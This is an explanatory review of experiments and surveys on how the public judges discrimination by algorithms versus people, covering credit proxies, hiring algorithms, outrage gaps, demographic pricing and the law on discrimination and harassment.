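The Behavioural Insights Team's *Fairness perceptions of algorithms and proxy information* reports a spectator game about banks. The team, which applies behavioural research to public policy, ran the game in August and September 2019 with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which advised the British government.

Some participants played bank executives and chose the strategy of Bank A or Bank B. Bank A decided on loans using financial information such as salary, employment and debt, while Bank B used "advanced computing techniques" and a broader range of personal information. Executives earned £5 if they chose Bank A and £6.50 if they chose Bank B. The team then showed each of 1,828 spectators a pair of executives, one from each bank. Spectators could move money between the two in either direction in steps of 25p,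 and the team carried out one in five of their decisions.

A control group read only the general description of Bank B. The other spectators also read one of three warnings.

| Warning about Bank B | Average moved to Bank A's executive | Share who moved more than 75p |
|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 28p | 17.5% |
| Information linked to gender, such as salary and occupation, may lead it to offer men and women different levels of credit | 63p | 31.8% |
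| Information linked to ethnicity, such as salary, postcode and occupation, may lead it to offer ethnic groups different levels of credit | 64p | 33.5% |
| Social media data may lead it to offer different levels of credit to people with a larger and a smaller social media presence | 73p | 33.8% |

The averages for the three warnings adjust for spectators' age, income and similar characteristics. Without the adjustment, they are 62p, 63p and 76p.

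Moving 75p gives both executives £5.75, so a spectator who moves exactly that much may simply prefer equal pay. Moving more leaves Bank B's executive with less than the other executive, which suggests that the spectator disapproves of Bank B. The warnings raised the share of spectators who moved more than 75p from 17.5% to 33%.

Most spectators were milder. Even after a warning, 18% moved no money and 22% gave Bank B's executive more. On average, spectators moved 63p from Bank B's executive to Bank A's, leaving them with £5.87 and £5.63. Bank B's executive thus lost most of the extra pay after a warning, but choosing Bank B was still no worse on average than choosing Bank A.

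For comparison, the Behavioural Insights Team asked spectators to imagine that Bank B was registered in the Cayman Islands and paid no UK corporation tax. The control group moved 155p on average, 127p more than for the neutral description. The warnings about data had added 35p to 45p, so the team concluded that people mind such uses of data about a third as much as tax avoidance. The benchmark is rough because no real money depended on the tax question, and people might have been less severe if it had. The answers also depended on what spectators had already read, as those who had seen the social media warning moved only 108p.

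### Protected attributes and social media use

Under British law, a bank that relies on data linked to sex or race can commit indirect discrimination if it can't justify doing so, but social media use is not a protected attribute. Spectators nonetheless moved slightly less money in response to the warnings about gender and ethnicity than to the one about social media, though the differences between the three warnings were not statistically significant. If legal protection drove people's judgments, spectators should have moved clearly more for gender and ethnicity. Judging by the published standard errors, the true average amount moved for ethnicity could be anywhere from about 33p lower to about 14p higher than for social media.

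People evidently can find a use of data unfair even when it involves no protected attribute. They may have objected to each use for different reasons, since reading someone's social media profile is more intrusive than using her salary. Spectators who had read the social media warning also rated the accuracy of computer techniques lower, at 0.8 on a scale from −5 to 5, compared with about 1.5 after the other two warnings. But their doubts explain only a small part of the punishment. When the team adjusted for beliefs about accuracy, the social media warning still added 38p, and the other two about 30p each.

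The wording makes the gender and ethnicity results harder to interpret. Both warnings name salary as a problem, although Bank A uses salary too. Spectators may have reacted to the mention of unequal credit rather than to the data used. They also didn't learn which group would get less credit, whether Bank B had a good reason for using the data, or what the law says. The description didn't include enough information to determine whether Bank B was breaking the law.

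One further result does separate the protected attributes from social media. The team asked spectators to suppose that Bank B's predictions were more accurate than Bank A's, and asked how they would then change their transfers. The average transfer fell by 32p in the control group and 26p for social media, but by only 18p for gender and 17p for ethnicity. Spectators who had read about gender or ethnicity and had not expected Bank B to be more accurate hardly changed their transfers. On this point they were stricter than the law, since accuracy can help a bank to justify a neutral rule. But the team had not planned this comparison as its main test, and again no money was at stake.

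The experiment provides little evidence on whether people punish more when their own group is at risk. Women reacted somewhat more strongly than men to the gender warning, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.165). Only 13% of the sample belonged to ethnic minorities, so the experiment could reliably detect a difference between white and other spectators' reactions to the ethnicity warning only if it exceeded 100p. The team's summary still includes, with a caveat, the finding that those most at risk of discrimination object most.

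### Workers who think an algorithm has rejected them

Estornell, Zhang and colleagues wanted the views of people with something to lose, unlike the spectators, who judged a bank that would never assess them. *The Impact of Features Used by Algorithms on Perceptions of Fairness* (2024) reports their experiment on gig work, meaning short paid jobs that people find online. They recruited Americans on Mechanical Turk for a job naming dog breeds in photographs.

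The researchers described three hiring algorithms, which differed in whether the information they used was relevant to the job and whether applicants could control it. In a pilot survey, 50 people had rated eyesight and age as relevant but beyond a person's control, and parents' income and occupation as neither relevant nor controllable.

| Information the algorithm uses | Accuracy, version with small differences | Accuracy, version with large differences |
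|---|---|---|
| Performance on a test with dog photographs | 88.4% | 73.0% |
| Performance, eyesight and age | 91.6% | 81.9% |
| Performance, eyesight, age, and parents' income and occupation | 94.7% | 94.7% |

The researchers first asked 114 people, called selectors, to compare two of these algorithms, recommend one and say which was fairer. Selectors overwhelmingly recommended the more accurate one. They also judged the algorithm that uses parents' income and occupation to be fairer than either of the others, although the pilot survey had found this information irrelevant. They seem to have taken the gain in accuracy as proof that the information was relevant.

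Another 1,404 people applied for the job. These workers learned which algorithm would assess them, took the photograph test for 50 cents, and heard whether the algorithm had hired them. Those hired earned another 50 cents. All the workers then rated the process and received a $1 bonus, which they could share with the selector who had supposedly chosen the algorithm. In fact, no algorithm existed, and the researchers hired workers at random, as they told everyone afterwards.

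Workers who got the job gave higher fairness ratings than rejected workers but were no more likely to share the bonus. They cared little which algorithm had hired them, but rejected workers who knew the accuracy figures were more satisfied with the algorithms that used eyesight and age than with the one that used only performance. These rejected workers were also more inclined to call the decisions of the algorithms that used eyesight and age justified, though their fairness ratings did not differ significantly between algorithms.

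When rejected workers did not know the accuracy figures, they rated all three algorithms about the same. But fewer of them shared the bonus if the algorithm had used their parents' income and occupation, showing a dislike that did not appear in their ratings. However, only workers evaluated by that algorithm had to report this information, so some may have resented the question rather than considered the algorithm unfair.

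The results fit the surveys by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, in which relevance mattered much more than whether people can choose a characteristic. They also show that a group can object to the use of information that most people accept. Workers with poor eyesight rated the process about one point lower on a five-point scale than other workers did. The ratings of older workers and those whose parents earned little did not differ significantly from the rest.

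Estornell and colleagues left out race and gender to avoid legal complications, but age is also a protected attribute. British employers may not treat applicants worse because of their age unless they can justify it, and American federal law protects employees aged 40 and over. Rejected workers still preferred algorithms that used age. Those algorithms also used eyesight, so it isn't clear whether the workers would have accepted the use of age alone.

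### Choosing between an algorithm and a manager

*Aversion to Hiring Algorithms* (Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler, 2022) describes a hiring experiment that used gender. The researchers paid 744 Americans to solve puzzles, count zeros in grids of numbers, and then do a job that combined both tasks. Each worker earned another 50p if hired over a rival, and chose whether an algorithm or another participant, acting as manager, would decide. Managers always saw the workers' gender.

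When the algorithm also used gender, 47% of workers chose it over the manager, compared with 59% when it was blind to gender. Workers therefore acted on a preference for blinding in a decision that affected their pay, but 41% still preferred a manager who could see their gender to the blind algorithm. Self-interest also played a part, as both women and men were more likely to choose whichever option they expected to hire more people of their own gender.

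A third group of workers saw the formula of the algorithm that used gender:

Predicted score = 0.33 × puzzles + 0.39 × grids − 0.35 (if male) + 2.6

Under the algorithm's formula, a man had to solve about one more puzzle than a woman to get the same predicted score. The researchers had fitted the formula to real results, in which women did slightly better at the job than men with the same scores on the two tasks. An American employer could not lawfully use this formula, however accurate it was. But 51% of the workers who saw the formula, including how much it penalised men, chose the algorithm, about the same as when they knew only that it used gender.

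People who do the hiring often prefer blinding too, even when it makes their decisions worse. In *Bias Is Not Color Blind*, Rabinovitch and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which 3,621 people selected candidates. Some selection tests favour one gender or race, so recruiters need to know a candidate's group to correct the score. Participants often avoided finding out, which made their selections less accurate and more biased.

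### When treating groups equally costs money

In *Discrimination Preferences*, Gagnon and Nosenzo (2026) made some decisions costly for participants. By contrast, spectators who punish a bank lose nothing, and workers who refuse to share a bonus gain by it. The 3,537 British participants, who matched the adult population in age, ethnicity and sex, decided how to allocate £2 bonuses among people who copied lines of text. No algorithm was involved. Participants typically saw a pool of six men and six women, or six Black and six white workers, and had to reward six of the 12. They knew each group's average productivity. They could choose how many workers to reward from each group or ask for a random draw, but could not pick individuals.

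When the groups were equally productive, more than nine in ten participants treated them equally, whether the groups were men and women or Black and white workers. When one group was 50% more productive on average, 58% of participants favoured it if the groups were men and women, and 45% if they were Black and white workers. These participants earned nothing extra by doing so. They apparently thought the more productive group deserved more of the bonuses, even though some of its members had done less work than people in the other group.

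In other rounds, participants earned up to 33% more for each worker they chose from one of the groups. When the groups were equally productive, 75% gave up this money to treat them equally. When the more profitable group was also more productive on average, only 32% did. Most participants were therefore willing to pay to avoid discrimination with no basis in performance, but not to avoid statistical discrimination. The expected sacrifice was small, however, because each participant had only a 5% chance that one of their decisions would count.

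Under the Equality Act, a British employer who gave men more bonuses because men did more work on average would be discriminating directly, just as if he liked men better. The Act also protects sex and race equally at work, whereas participants were more willing to discriminate by gender than by ethnicity. But participants had less information than most employers, who can usually check how much each person has done, and some might have rewarded individual performance if they could.

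Kuhn and Osaki's American respondents, by contrast, rated statistical discrimination no differently on average from discrimination out of dislike. That may be because the business owner they judged always had some reason to prefer one race, such as customers' prejudice. The British participants had no reason to favour either of two equally productive groups unless they cared more about one of them.

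People also use gender when they decide who deserves help. *The Boy Crisis* (Cappelen, Falch and Tungodden, 2019) found in an experiment with more than 5,000 Americans that participants were less generous to men who had performed poorly than to women who had. *Why society offers less sympathy when men fall behind*, from the American Institute for Boys and Men, gives a likely reason. When a worker earned nothing after performing poorly, 53% of respondents blamed a lack of effort if the worker was a man, and 44% if the worker was a woman. Beliefs about effort accounted for about half of the difference in willingness to help men and women. These participants judged individuals by their beliefs about the group, as an algorithm does when it uses gender or race.

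*Fair Discrimination*, an experiment registered by O'Leary, Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Sørensen (2025), would test whether people who lose out from unequal treatment still resent it when the statistics behind it are unbiased. It pairs 4,050 participants and gives one member of each pair a smaller budget to invest. The disadvantaged member then chooses either to give both members 50 cents or to take 75 cents and leave the other with nothing.

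### Fairness ratings, job applications and purchases

In *Inclusive AI in hiring* (Ip, 2025), participants in mock labour markets decided whether to apply for a competitive job. They rated gender-blind algorithms as the fairest, but algorithms that gave men and women an equal chance of success attracted the most female applicants. A woman can consider a blind algorithm fair and still prefer one that gives her better odds. An employer who wants more women to apply would therefore choose a different algorithm from an employer who wants applicants to approve of the procedure.

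Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke (2026), in *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency*, paid participants to write job applications and decide whether to submit them. Some knew that evaluators would see their gender, and others knew that it would stay hidden, but this made no difference to how many applied. When ChatGPT replaced human evaluators, however, the share who applied fell by 4.6 percentage points among women and 3.2 among men. Dargnies and colleagues' workers had responded to blinding, but they knew that the unblinded algorithm used gender in its predictions, and they could avoid it without giving up the chance of being hired. Irlenbusch and colleagues' participants knew only whether evaluators would see their gender, and anyone who objected had to give up the chance of the higher payment.

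Gagnon and Nosenzo also asked participants what share of their wage an employer's hiring policy would be worth to them. On average, they valued a ban on favouring one of two equally productive groups at 5%, and a ban on statistical discrimination at 3%. One in six valued a policy in favour of statistical discrimination at 2% or more. Nobody had to take a pay cut, so these figures may overstate what people would give up.

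There is even less evidence about customers. The Behavioural Insights Team suggests that a bank might lose business if people learned that it used proxies, but cautions that few customers switch banks even when they are unhappy. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues expect some people to buy cheaper insurance even on terms they call unacceptable. Banks that fear losing customers have a reason not to explain which data they use, so many people who would object may never find out.

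## Experiments that compare discrimination by algorithms and by people

In 2019, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his Apple Card let him borrow 20 times as much as his wife, although her credit score was higher. When she asked why, he wrote, a customer service representative replied, "I swear we're not discriminating; it's just the algorithm." New York's financial regulator later found that Goldman Sachs, the bank behind the card, had not discriminated by sex, according to the University of Colorado Boulder's *Consumers are more tolerant when algorithms drive price discrimination*. The representative apparently expected the customer to mind less if software had set the limit. Several research teams have tested this expectation by describing the same unequal treatment to all participants and varying only whether a person or an algorithm carries it out.

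The law applies the same rules to discrimination by algorithms and by people. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants over 40 allege that Workday's AI tools, which many employers use to screen applications, discriminate by age. Ohio Employer Law Blog (2026) concludes from the case that employers cannot escape liability by buying the tool from a vendor. In a discussion published by JAMS, an American arbitration company, the employment lawyer Evandro Gigante said that the legal analysis is the same whether a manager, a spreadsheet or an algorithm makes a hiring decision. But the same rules can produce different results for people and algorithms, because some American discrimination claims depend on intent and software has no intent of its own.

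### Less outrage at the algorithm

The best-known experiments are in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, by Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2022). The eight experiments had more than 3,900 participants in total, according to the press release, *People less outraged by gender discrimination caused by algorithms* (2022).

In most versions, participants read about AeonTech, a software company that hires almost no women although many apply. An audit traces this to the first stage of hiring, where each application gets between one and five stars and women's applications systematically get fewer. A committee of executives sees only the applications with the most stars. Half of the participants read that a human resources specialist gives the stars, and the other half read that a self-learning algorithm does. The story resembles that of a recruiting tool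 Amazon developed and then scrapped because it marked down résumés containing the word "women's".

Participants rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they agreed that the discrimination made them angry, outraged and disgusted. Their outrage score was the average of the three ratings. Among 770 Americans, the mean score was 61 for the algorithm and 73 for the specialist, a gap of 0.42 standard deviations. With a gap this size, a randomly chosen reader of the specialist's story would be more outraged than a randomly chosen reader of the algorithm's story about 62% of the time.

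Bigman and colleagues repeated the comparison with other groups of people and other kinds of discrimination.

| Sample | Kind of discrimination | Gap in outrage (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 122 people | Race | 0.80 |
| 241 people | Gender | 0.46 |
| 770 Americans (main experiment) | Gender | 0.42 |
| 240 people | Race | 0.39 |
| 241 people | Age | 0.34 |
| 155 Norwegian technology workers | Gender | 0.34 |
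| 783 people in the US and Canada, in four groups | Gender | 0.28 |
| 1,503 people roughly matching the UK population | Gender | 0.26 |

The gap is largest in the smallest sample, where chance has the most influence, and smallest in the largest sample. Twice, the researchers recruited more participants after the first batch showed no significant difference, which makes a false positive more likely. However, they had registered the extra recruitment in advance, and the results remained significant after a statistical correction. All eight comparisons point the same way, so the effect is probably real but modest, and most people were still outraged by the algorithm.

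### Perceived prejudice

Bigman and colleagues attribute the gap in outrage to perceived motive. Participants in the main experiment also rated whether the specialist or the algorithm was sexist, was prejudiced, disliked women and did not want to hire them for skilled jobs. The specialist averaged 75 out of 100 and the algorithm 59. Once the researchers adjusted for these ratings, the gap in outrage disappeared.

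This adjustment shows only that the two ratings are correlated, so the team also tried to change how prejudiced the algorithm seemed. Some participants read that its programmers worked for a firm known for treating women badly, and others read that they worked for a firm that was founded and run by women and paid both sexes equally. On a seven-point scale, outrage averaged 5.83 in the first group and 4.96 in the second. The algorithm from the sexist firm caused about as much outrage as a human recruiter (5.85). But participants may have been angry at the firm for underpaying women rather than at the algorithm.

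A second attempt avoided this problem by leaving out the programmers. It described the algorithm either as a calculating tool or as humanlike, with tastes and opinions. The humanlike description raised perceived prejudice from 46 to 60 out of 100, but outrage stayed at 52. Bigman and colleagues suggest that people also trust and forgive humanlike machines more, which would cancel out the effect of perceived prejudice. If so, prejudice is only part of the explanation.

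Ignorance about AI does not seem to cause the gap. The gap was largest among the Norwegian workers who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI, and absent among those who rated their knowledge lowest.

Companies also got less praise when they used an algorithm. In another experiment, participants read about companies that hired unusually many women because the screener systematically rated women higher than men. The company with a human screener scored 51 out of 100 for praise, and the one with an algorithm scored 42. Marking men down because of their sex is also direct discrimination, unless the rules on positive action allow it. But the researchers presented it as gender equality, and participants gave the company with a human screener a blame score of only 20.

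### Whether the company is legally liable

In the last experiment, Bigman and colleagues asked 240 men to judge a lawsuit and kept 225 of them in the sample. They recruited only men to get the views of people the discrimination did not harm. The men read the AeonTech story and learned that rejected applicants were suing for intentional discrimination under Title VII. They then rated whether the company had acted with discriminatory intent and was liable. The average rating was 67 out of 100 when the specialist had rated the applications and 49 when the algorithm had. Perceived prejudice again accounted for most of the difference.

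This difference is partly defensible under American law, because intent is much harder to prove when an algorithm marks women down without using sex as an input than when a specialist knowingly does so. The story did not specify whether the algorithm used sex as an input. If the algorithm did, the applicants would not need to prove hostility towards women.

The instructions obscured this point by telling participants that such a claim requires "showing intentional prejudice". The law does not require this, as the *Manhart* ruling on pension contributions shows. The instructions also presented intentional discrimination as only one type of claim, without describing the other type, disparate impact, which requires no intent. AeonTech's applicants could bring a disparate-impact claim, and participants might have judged the specialist and the algorithm alike if asked about one.

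Under EU law, the test is the reason for a decision, not the decision-maker's state of mind. If the women got fewer stars because of their sex, the discrimination is direct, whether a person or an algorithm gave the stars. A European court that reduced liability because an algorithm cannot be prejudiced would be applying the wrong test. The rules on evidence also help applicants facing an opaque algorithm. In *Danfoss* (1989), which concerned a pay system that employees could not understand, the EU Court of Justice held that once women show that they earn less on average, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate.

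The public's view of intent matters more in the US, where juries can decide claims of intentional discrimination, while judges decide disparate-impact claims. The effect on a jury may be smaller than in the experiment, since juries include women. In the British sample, men were clearly less outraged by the algorithm than by the human, but the gap among women was smaller and just short of statistical significance.

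Business Law Today's *Why AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Are More Dangerous to Employers* warns companies not to expect leniency. It cites survey data showing that about two-thirds of Americans would not want to apply to an employer that uses AI to make hiring decisions. More than 90% of people aged 65 and over, who often sit on juries, are concerned about AI bias.

One experiment by Bigman and colleagues suggests how both findings can be true. They measured 458 participants' outrage at the company before and after the participants learned about the discrimination.

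| Who screens applications | Outrage before | Outrage after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 11 | 60 | 49 |
| Algorithm | 24 | 65 | 41 |

People disliked the company's use of an algorithm from the start, and learning about the discrimination increased their outrage less than it did when a specialist had discriminated. Afterwards, outrage at the two companies did not differ significantly. A juror who already objects to automated hiring might therefore be no more lenient towards a company that used an algorithm than towards one that used a specialist, even if she thinks the software had no harmful intent.

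### Prices that depend on age, gender and income

*Demographic Pricing in the Digital Age* (Duani, Barasch and Morwitz, 2024) found that customers also tolerate unequal prices better when an algorithm sets them. The Apple Card complaint prompted the research. Its four experiments had between 276 and 469 participants each, according to Columbia Business School.

In one experiment, more than 350 people imagined looking for an insurance policy and coming across an article about an insurer that based its prices on customers' personal characteristics, such as age, gender and socioeconomic status. Some participants read that a sales manager set the prices, and others that an algorithm did. Those who read about the algorithm considered the prices fairer and were more likely to buy. Duani and colleagues found that people feel less judged by an algorithm than by a person and consider its decisions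 more justified and less exploitative.

The three characteristics have a different legal status, which also depends on the type of insurance.

| Price depends on | United States | EU and UK |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Lawful for car insurance in most states; insurers selling individual health policies may charge older adults up to three times as much as younger ones | Lawful under EU law; lawful in the UK if the insurer relies on relevant and reliable information about risk |
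| Gender | Lawful for car and life insurance in most states; unlawful for individual health policies since 2014 | Unlawful for new policies since 21 December 2012 |
| Socioeconomic status | Not a protected attribute under federal law | Not a protected attribute under EU or UK equality law; lawful unless it amounts to indirect discrimination |

None of these rules depends on whether a manager or an algorithm sets the price. The article mentioned the characteristics together, so each fairness rating covers both prices that are lawful in most places and prices that are not, and the experiment cannot show whether people distinguish between them. Participants rated the algorithm's prices as fairer than the manager's, but they may have thought both unfair. Dutch respondents gave gender-based car insurance premiums a fairness score of 1.73 out of 5 in a survey about AI in insurance.

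Other experiments by Duani and colleagues involved show tickets, shops and hotels. The law on charging men and women different prices for the same thing is less settled in the US than in Europe, where it is generally prohibited. US federal law has no general ban, though New York State has prohibited different prices for similar men's and women's products since 2020. *Fairness, Welfare, and Equity in Personalized Pricing* (2020) found no clear anti-discrimination principles for prices based on how much a customer values a product.

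The preference for algorithms weakened when prices varied over time instead of between people, as with higher fares at busy hours. It also weakened when the unequal prices served a social purpose, such as discounts for disadvantaged customers. USC Marshall School of Business' *Research* (2024) reports that people then preferred a human to set the price, but Duani and colleagues' own summary mentions only a weaker preference for algorithms. Either way, people seem to value an algorithm's lack of motives more when they suspect bad motives than when the motive is good.

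Duani warns that if an algorithm carries out a pricing practice that customers would normally consider unjust, they may not complain about it. She wants regulators to watch such pricing closely.

### How members of the affected groups react

Most participants in these experiments judged discrimination as outside observers or as ordinary customers. In *Like Human, Like Algorithm*, Sarial-Abi and Giannetti (2026) studied women, African Americans and older people who learn that an algorithm has discriminated against their own group. They argue that such people react badly when the algorithm seems to sort people by stereotypes, as humans do.

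In the first test of the argument, 191 women read about a technology company whose recruiting algorithm was biased. On average, they rated the company 2.53 out of 7 when the algorithm had put women at a disadvantage and 3.55 when it had favoured them. The women also rated how much the algorithm judged female applicants by traits that people associate with women, such as being emotional. They thought it did this more when it had put women at a disadvantage, and this perception accounted for about a fifth of the difference in their ratings of the company.

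Three further experiments varied the cause of the discrimination. The table gives average opinions on seven-point scales, where a higher score is more favourable. The hospital's score measures willingness to recommend it.

| Cause | Participants and setting | Without this cause | With this cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training data did not represent the group well | 366 African Americans; face recognition at a hospital | 4.04 | 3.24 |
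| The algorithm relied on a proxy | 380 African Americans; car insurance | 2.34 | 1.81 |
| The algorithm applied statistics about the group | 422 women; courses offered by a university | 4.11 | 4.66 |

Unrepresentative data and proxies made opinions worse, while statistics improved them. The law tends to do the opposite. A company may be able to justify the effects of unrepresentative data or a proxy, but accurate statistics are no defence to treating women worse because of their sex. Kuhn and Osaki found similar leniency towards reliable statistics among Americans who judged a business owner. The university experiment also showed that women can be lenient even when the statistics count against women. Scores in different rows are not comparable because the organisations, the groups and the harm all differed.

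Sarial-Abi and Giannetti also examined 2,244 complaints about financial companies that older Americans filed with a federal agency between 2018 and 2021 and that mentioned algorithms, software or similar terms. Complaints about discrimination used more negative language and more often contained words linked to stereotypes of older people. This evidence is weak because the researchers used keywords to identify both discrimination and stereotyping. They counted any word containing "fair" as a sign of discrimination, which would include a reference to the Fair Credit Reporting Act, and they counted "cottage" and "vacation" as signs of stereotyping.

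None of these studies included discrimination by a person, so they do not contradict Bigman and colleagues. A humanlike algorithm may anger the people it harms more than other algorithms do, but less than a prejudiced manager would. The studies are in some tension with the experiment in which describing an algorithm as humanlike did not change outrage. But that description gave the algorithm general tastes and opinions, whereas Sarial-Abi and Giannetti measured whether the algorithm seemed to apply stereotypes. Their participants also all belonged to the disadvantaged group.

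### Willingness to act

Outrage matters partly because it can lead people to protest or complain. In *When AI is sexist*, Akay, Kanero and Bagci (2026) tested whether people are less willing to act when AI discriminates than when people do. In Türkiye, 337 participants each read an invented news report about AI systems discriminating against women, industry experts discriminating against women, or an unrelated topic. A second, nearly identical experiment had 342 American participants.

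In both countries, participants saw about as much discrimination in the report on AI as in the one on experts, but considered AI less of a threat to women. In Turkey, the average threat ratings on a seven-point scale were 5.56 for the experts, 4.52 for AI and 3.26 for the unrelated topic. Participants were rating AI systems in general and a profession in general, so their answers may partly reflect how common they think each kind of discrimination is.

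Participants also rated how likely they were to donate, protest or sign a petition for the equal treatment of women. Their answers did not differ significantly between the three reports in either country. Because even reading about human discrimination did not raise willingness to act, this result does not show that people fight discrimination by AI as hard as discrimination by humans. Willingness was already high, especially among Turkish women, who averaged 5.96 out of 7. Akay and colleagues note that shortly before the study, Turkish news had covered killings of women and American news had covered abortion restrictions.

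The questions also concerned women's equality in general rather than action against the organisation in the report. People may respond differently when they can retaliate against whoever treated them badly. In *Understanding the Impact of Algorithmic Discrimination on Unethical Consumer Behavior*, Sun, Pei and colleagues (2025) asked people to imagine that a restaurant's AI agent had discriminated against them. These people were more willing than others to keep quiet about a bill that was too low, and expected to feel less guilty about it. The study had no human comparison, so it is unclear whether discrimination by a waiter would have had the same effect.

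### Why fairness ratings differ between experiments

Fairness ratings seem to conflict. In the experiment that measured outrage twice, Bigman and colleagues also asked how fair AeonTech's hiring was. The average ratings were 18 out of 100 with the algorithm and 20 with the specialist, not a significant difference. Yet Duani and colleagues' participants considered prices fairer when an algorithm set them. Choi and Chao (2024), in *For Me or Against Me?*, report a similar preference from six experiments with 2,794 people, mostly about decisions at work. When a decision went against participants, they considered AI fairer than a human, partly because they believed AI has no emotions.

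The difference probably comes from how much the participants knew. Those who judged AeonTech had read that its screening systematically gave women fewer stars. On average they rated its hiring as very unfair, which left the scores little room to differ. Someone who loses a dispute at work can't be sure the decision was biased and has to guess from what she knows about the decision-maker. *Assumptions About Algorithms’ Capacity for Discrimination* reports seven studies in which people assumed that algorithms discriminate less than humans, and were more interested in being evaluated by an algorithm when they feared discrimination. According to Choi and Chao, this preference disappeared in those studies when people learned that algorithms train on past human judgments. In their own experiments, they found that a reminder of AI's biases also narrowed the gap.

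Not every algorithm has this advantage. *Exploring Consumer Perceptions of Fairness in Human-Developed vs. AI-Based Pricing Algorithms* (Mamen and Hem, 2025) surveyed 600 fans of English Premier League football about prices that change with demand. The fans thought algorithms designed by people were more transparent, and therefore fairer, than AI-driven ones. The prices did not depend on age or gender, so the fans had less reason to value a decision-maker without prejudice.

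Employers rarely tell a rejected female applicant that their screening scores women lower, so she has to decide whether to complain while unsure why she was rejected. People seem most inclined to trust an algorithm when they have this kind of uncertainty, so she is probably less likely to suspect a biased algorithm than a biased manager, even though the law may protect her equally well against both.

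## Studies that set public judgments beside legal ones

A direct test of whether public judgments match the law would compare people's fairness ratings of a lawful and an unlawful use of gender or race by the same kind of algorithm. No such experiment seems to have appeared, even in 2025 or 2026. In the closest study, Lima and colleagues compared fair, affirmative and discriminatory algorithms. But people had to imagine which groups the algorithms favoured, so it is unclear which algorithms would be lawful, and the researchers did not explain the law to participants.

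The gap may exist because the field is divided. In *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness*, Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026) describe research on the topic as fragmented across computer science, law, ethics and social science. They want to bring these disciplines together, but they mainly compare perceived fairness with mathematical criteria, such as equal selection rates for all groups, rather than with legal rules.

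There is better evidence on human decisions than on algorithmic ones. Researchers have asked the public when unequal treatment at work counts as discrimination, asked judges similar questions, and told people that a kind of discrimination is legal or illegal.

### A refused raise

McElhattan, Nielsen and Weinberg surveyed 2,087 American adults from a nationally representative panel for *Race and Determinations of Discrimination* (2017). They used a factorial survey, an experiment that varies several details of a vignette at once. In one version, Samuel Washington, a Black employee with ten years at the company and good evaluations, asks for a raise, and his supervisor refuses. A few days later, a white colleague with the same experience and similar evaluations asks for one and gets it.

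In other versions, the supervisor refuses a white worker a raise and gives it to a colleague of another race. The versions also differed in whether the worker had been there for one year or ten, whether his evaluations were good or poor, and whether the company had a grievance procedure, a history of offensive remarks about minorities, or both. There were 24 versions, and each respondent read three.

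Respondents rated how likely it was that the refusal was discrimination, from 1 (very unlikely) to 7 (very likely). The average rating was 5.19, just above the point labelled "more likely than not", which is also the standard of proof in American civil cases. A court would let the employer explain the refusal before deciding. The vignettes gave no explanation, so respondents had to estimate how likely it was that race was the reason, and no answer was legally right or wrong.

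| Respondents | Supervisor refuses a Black worker | Supervisor refuses a white worker |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 5.78 | 5.04 |
| Latino | 5.25 | 5.09 |
| White | 5.22 | 5.13 |

White respondents saw about as much discrimination when the worker was white as when the worker was Black, while Black respondents saw more when the worker was Black. Title VII protects both workers equally. Black respondents may well accept that principle but think that race explains more refusals when the worker is Black. McElhattan and colleagues cite a survey in which 28% of Black workers and 6% of white workers reported unfair treatment because of their race. Kuhn and Osaki's experiment is a better test of whether people accept equal protection, because its respondents knew that race was the reason.

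Respondents also saw more discrimination when the worker had good evaluations (5.39) than when he had poor ones (4.99). His evaluations should have made little difference, since the colleague who got the raise had similar ones. The company's history of offensive remarks had no significant effect. American courts also tend to give little weight to remarks unconnected to the decision. But the published averages combine Black and white workers, and remarks about minorities are hardly evidence of bias against a white worker.

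The details of the story and the respondents' own characteristics explained only about 4% of the variation in ratings. People who read the same story therefore disagreed a lot, mostly for reasons the survey did not capture.

### Judges and the public on sexual harassment

The survey was part of a larger project described in the American Bar Foundation's *Contested Constructions of Discrimination*. The project's researchers also surveyed state and federal trial judges and interviewed 80 of them. *What is Sexual Harassment?* (Weinberg and Nielsen, 2017) compared the answers of 199 judges with those of 1,883 members of the public.

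American law treats sexual harassment at work as a form of sex discrimination. A victim can show either that someone made sex a condition of a job or promotion, or that sexual conduct was severe or pervasive enough to create a hostile working environment. In the vignettes, an employee leaves a company after someone there compliments their outfit, rubs their shoulders or repeatedly emails them sexual jokes. The researchers varied the conduct, the sex and rank of the people involved, and whether the company had a harassment policy. They gave participants no legal information and asked whether the employee had been sexually harassed, "given your understanding of law".

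The public answered yes 42% of the time and the judges 23%. The next table gives the percentages implied by Weinberg and Nielsen's regression for a boss and a subordinate at a company without a harassment policy.

| Boss's conduct | Public who see harassment | Judges who see harassment |
|---|---|---|
| A man compliments a woman's outfit | 44% | 3% |
| A man rubs a woman's shoulders | 65% | 17% |
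| A man repeatedly emails a woman sexual jokes | 77% | 50% |
| A woman repeatedly emails a man sexual jokes | 44% | 12% |

The judges were less ready than the public to find sexual harassment, and they distinguished more sharply between a compliment and repeated emails. The law requires this distinction because a single compliment is neither severe nor pervasive. Nearly half of the public would have called the compliment sexual harassment, so their idea of unlawful treatment was much broader than the legal one.

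The judges' answers are an imperfect guide to the law. Both groups, especially judges, were less likely to see harassment when the victim was a man. When a man harassed another man instead of a woman, the odds of seeing harassment fell by 91% among judges and 66% among the public. Yet the Supreme Court had ruled in *Oncale v. Sundowner Offshore Services* (1998) that Title VII covers harassment between men. Judges were also more likely to see harassment if the company had a policy against it, even an ambiguous one. A policy can help an employer defend itself in court, but it does not change what the harasser did.

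Only 11% of the federal judges and 18.5% of the state judges responded. About four in five of the judges who responded were men, and about four in five were 60 or older. Older members of the public were less likely than younger ones to see harassment, so age may explain part of the gap between the judges and the public.

People with legal training do not always differ from the public. The lawyers surveyed by Nyarko and colleagues had much the same preferences about blind algorithms. These lawyers said which tool they preferred, whereas Weinberg and Nielsen's judges said how they understood the law. Legal training may change what people know about the law more than what they consider fair.

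### The everyday word and the legal one

The public and the law may disagree partly about what "discrimination" means. The American Bar Foundation's project found that people differ in how closely their idea of discrimination matches the legal definition.

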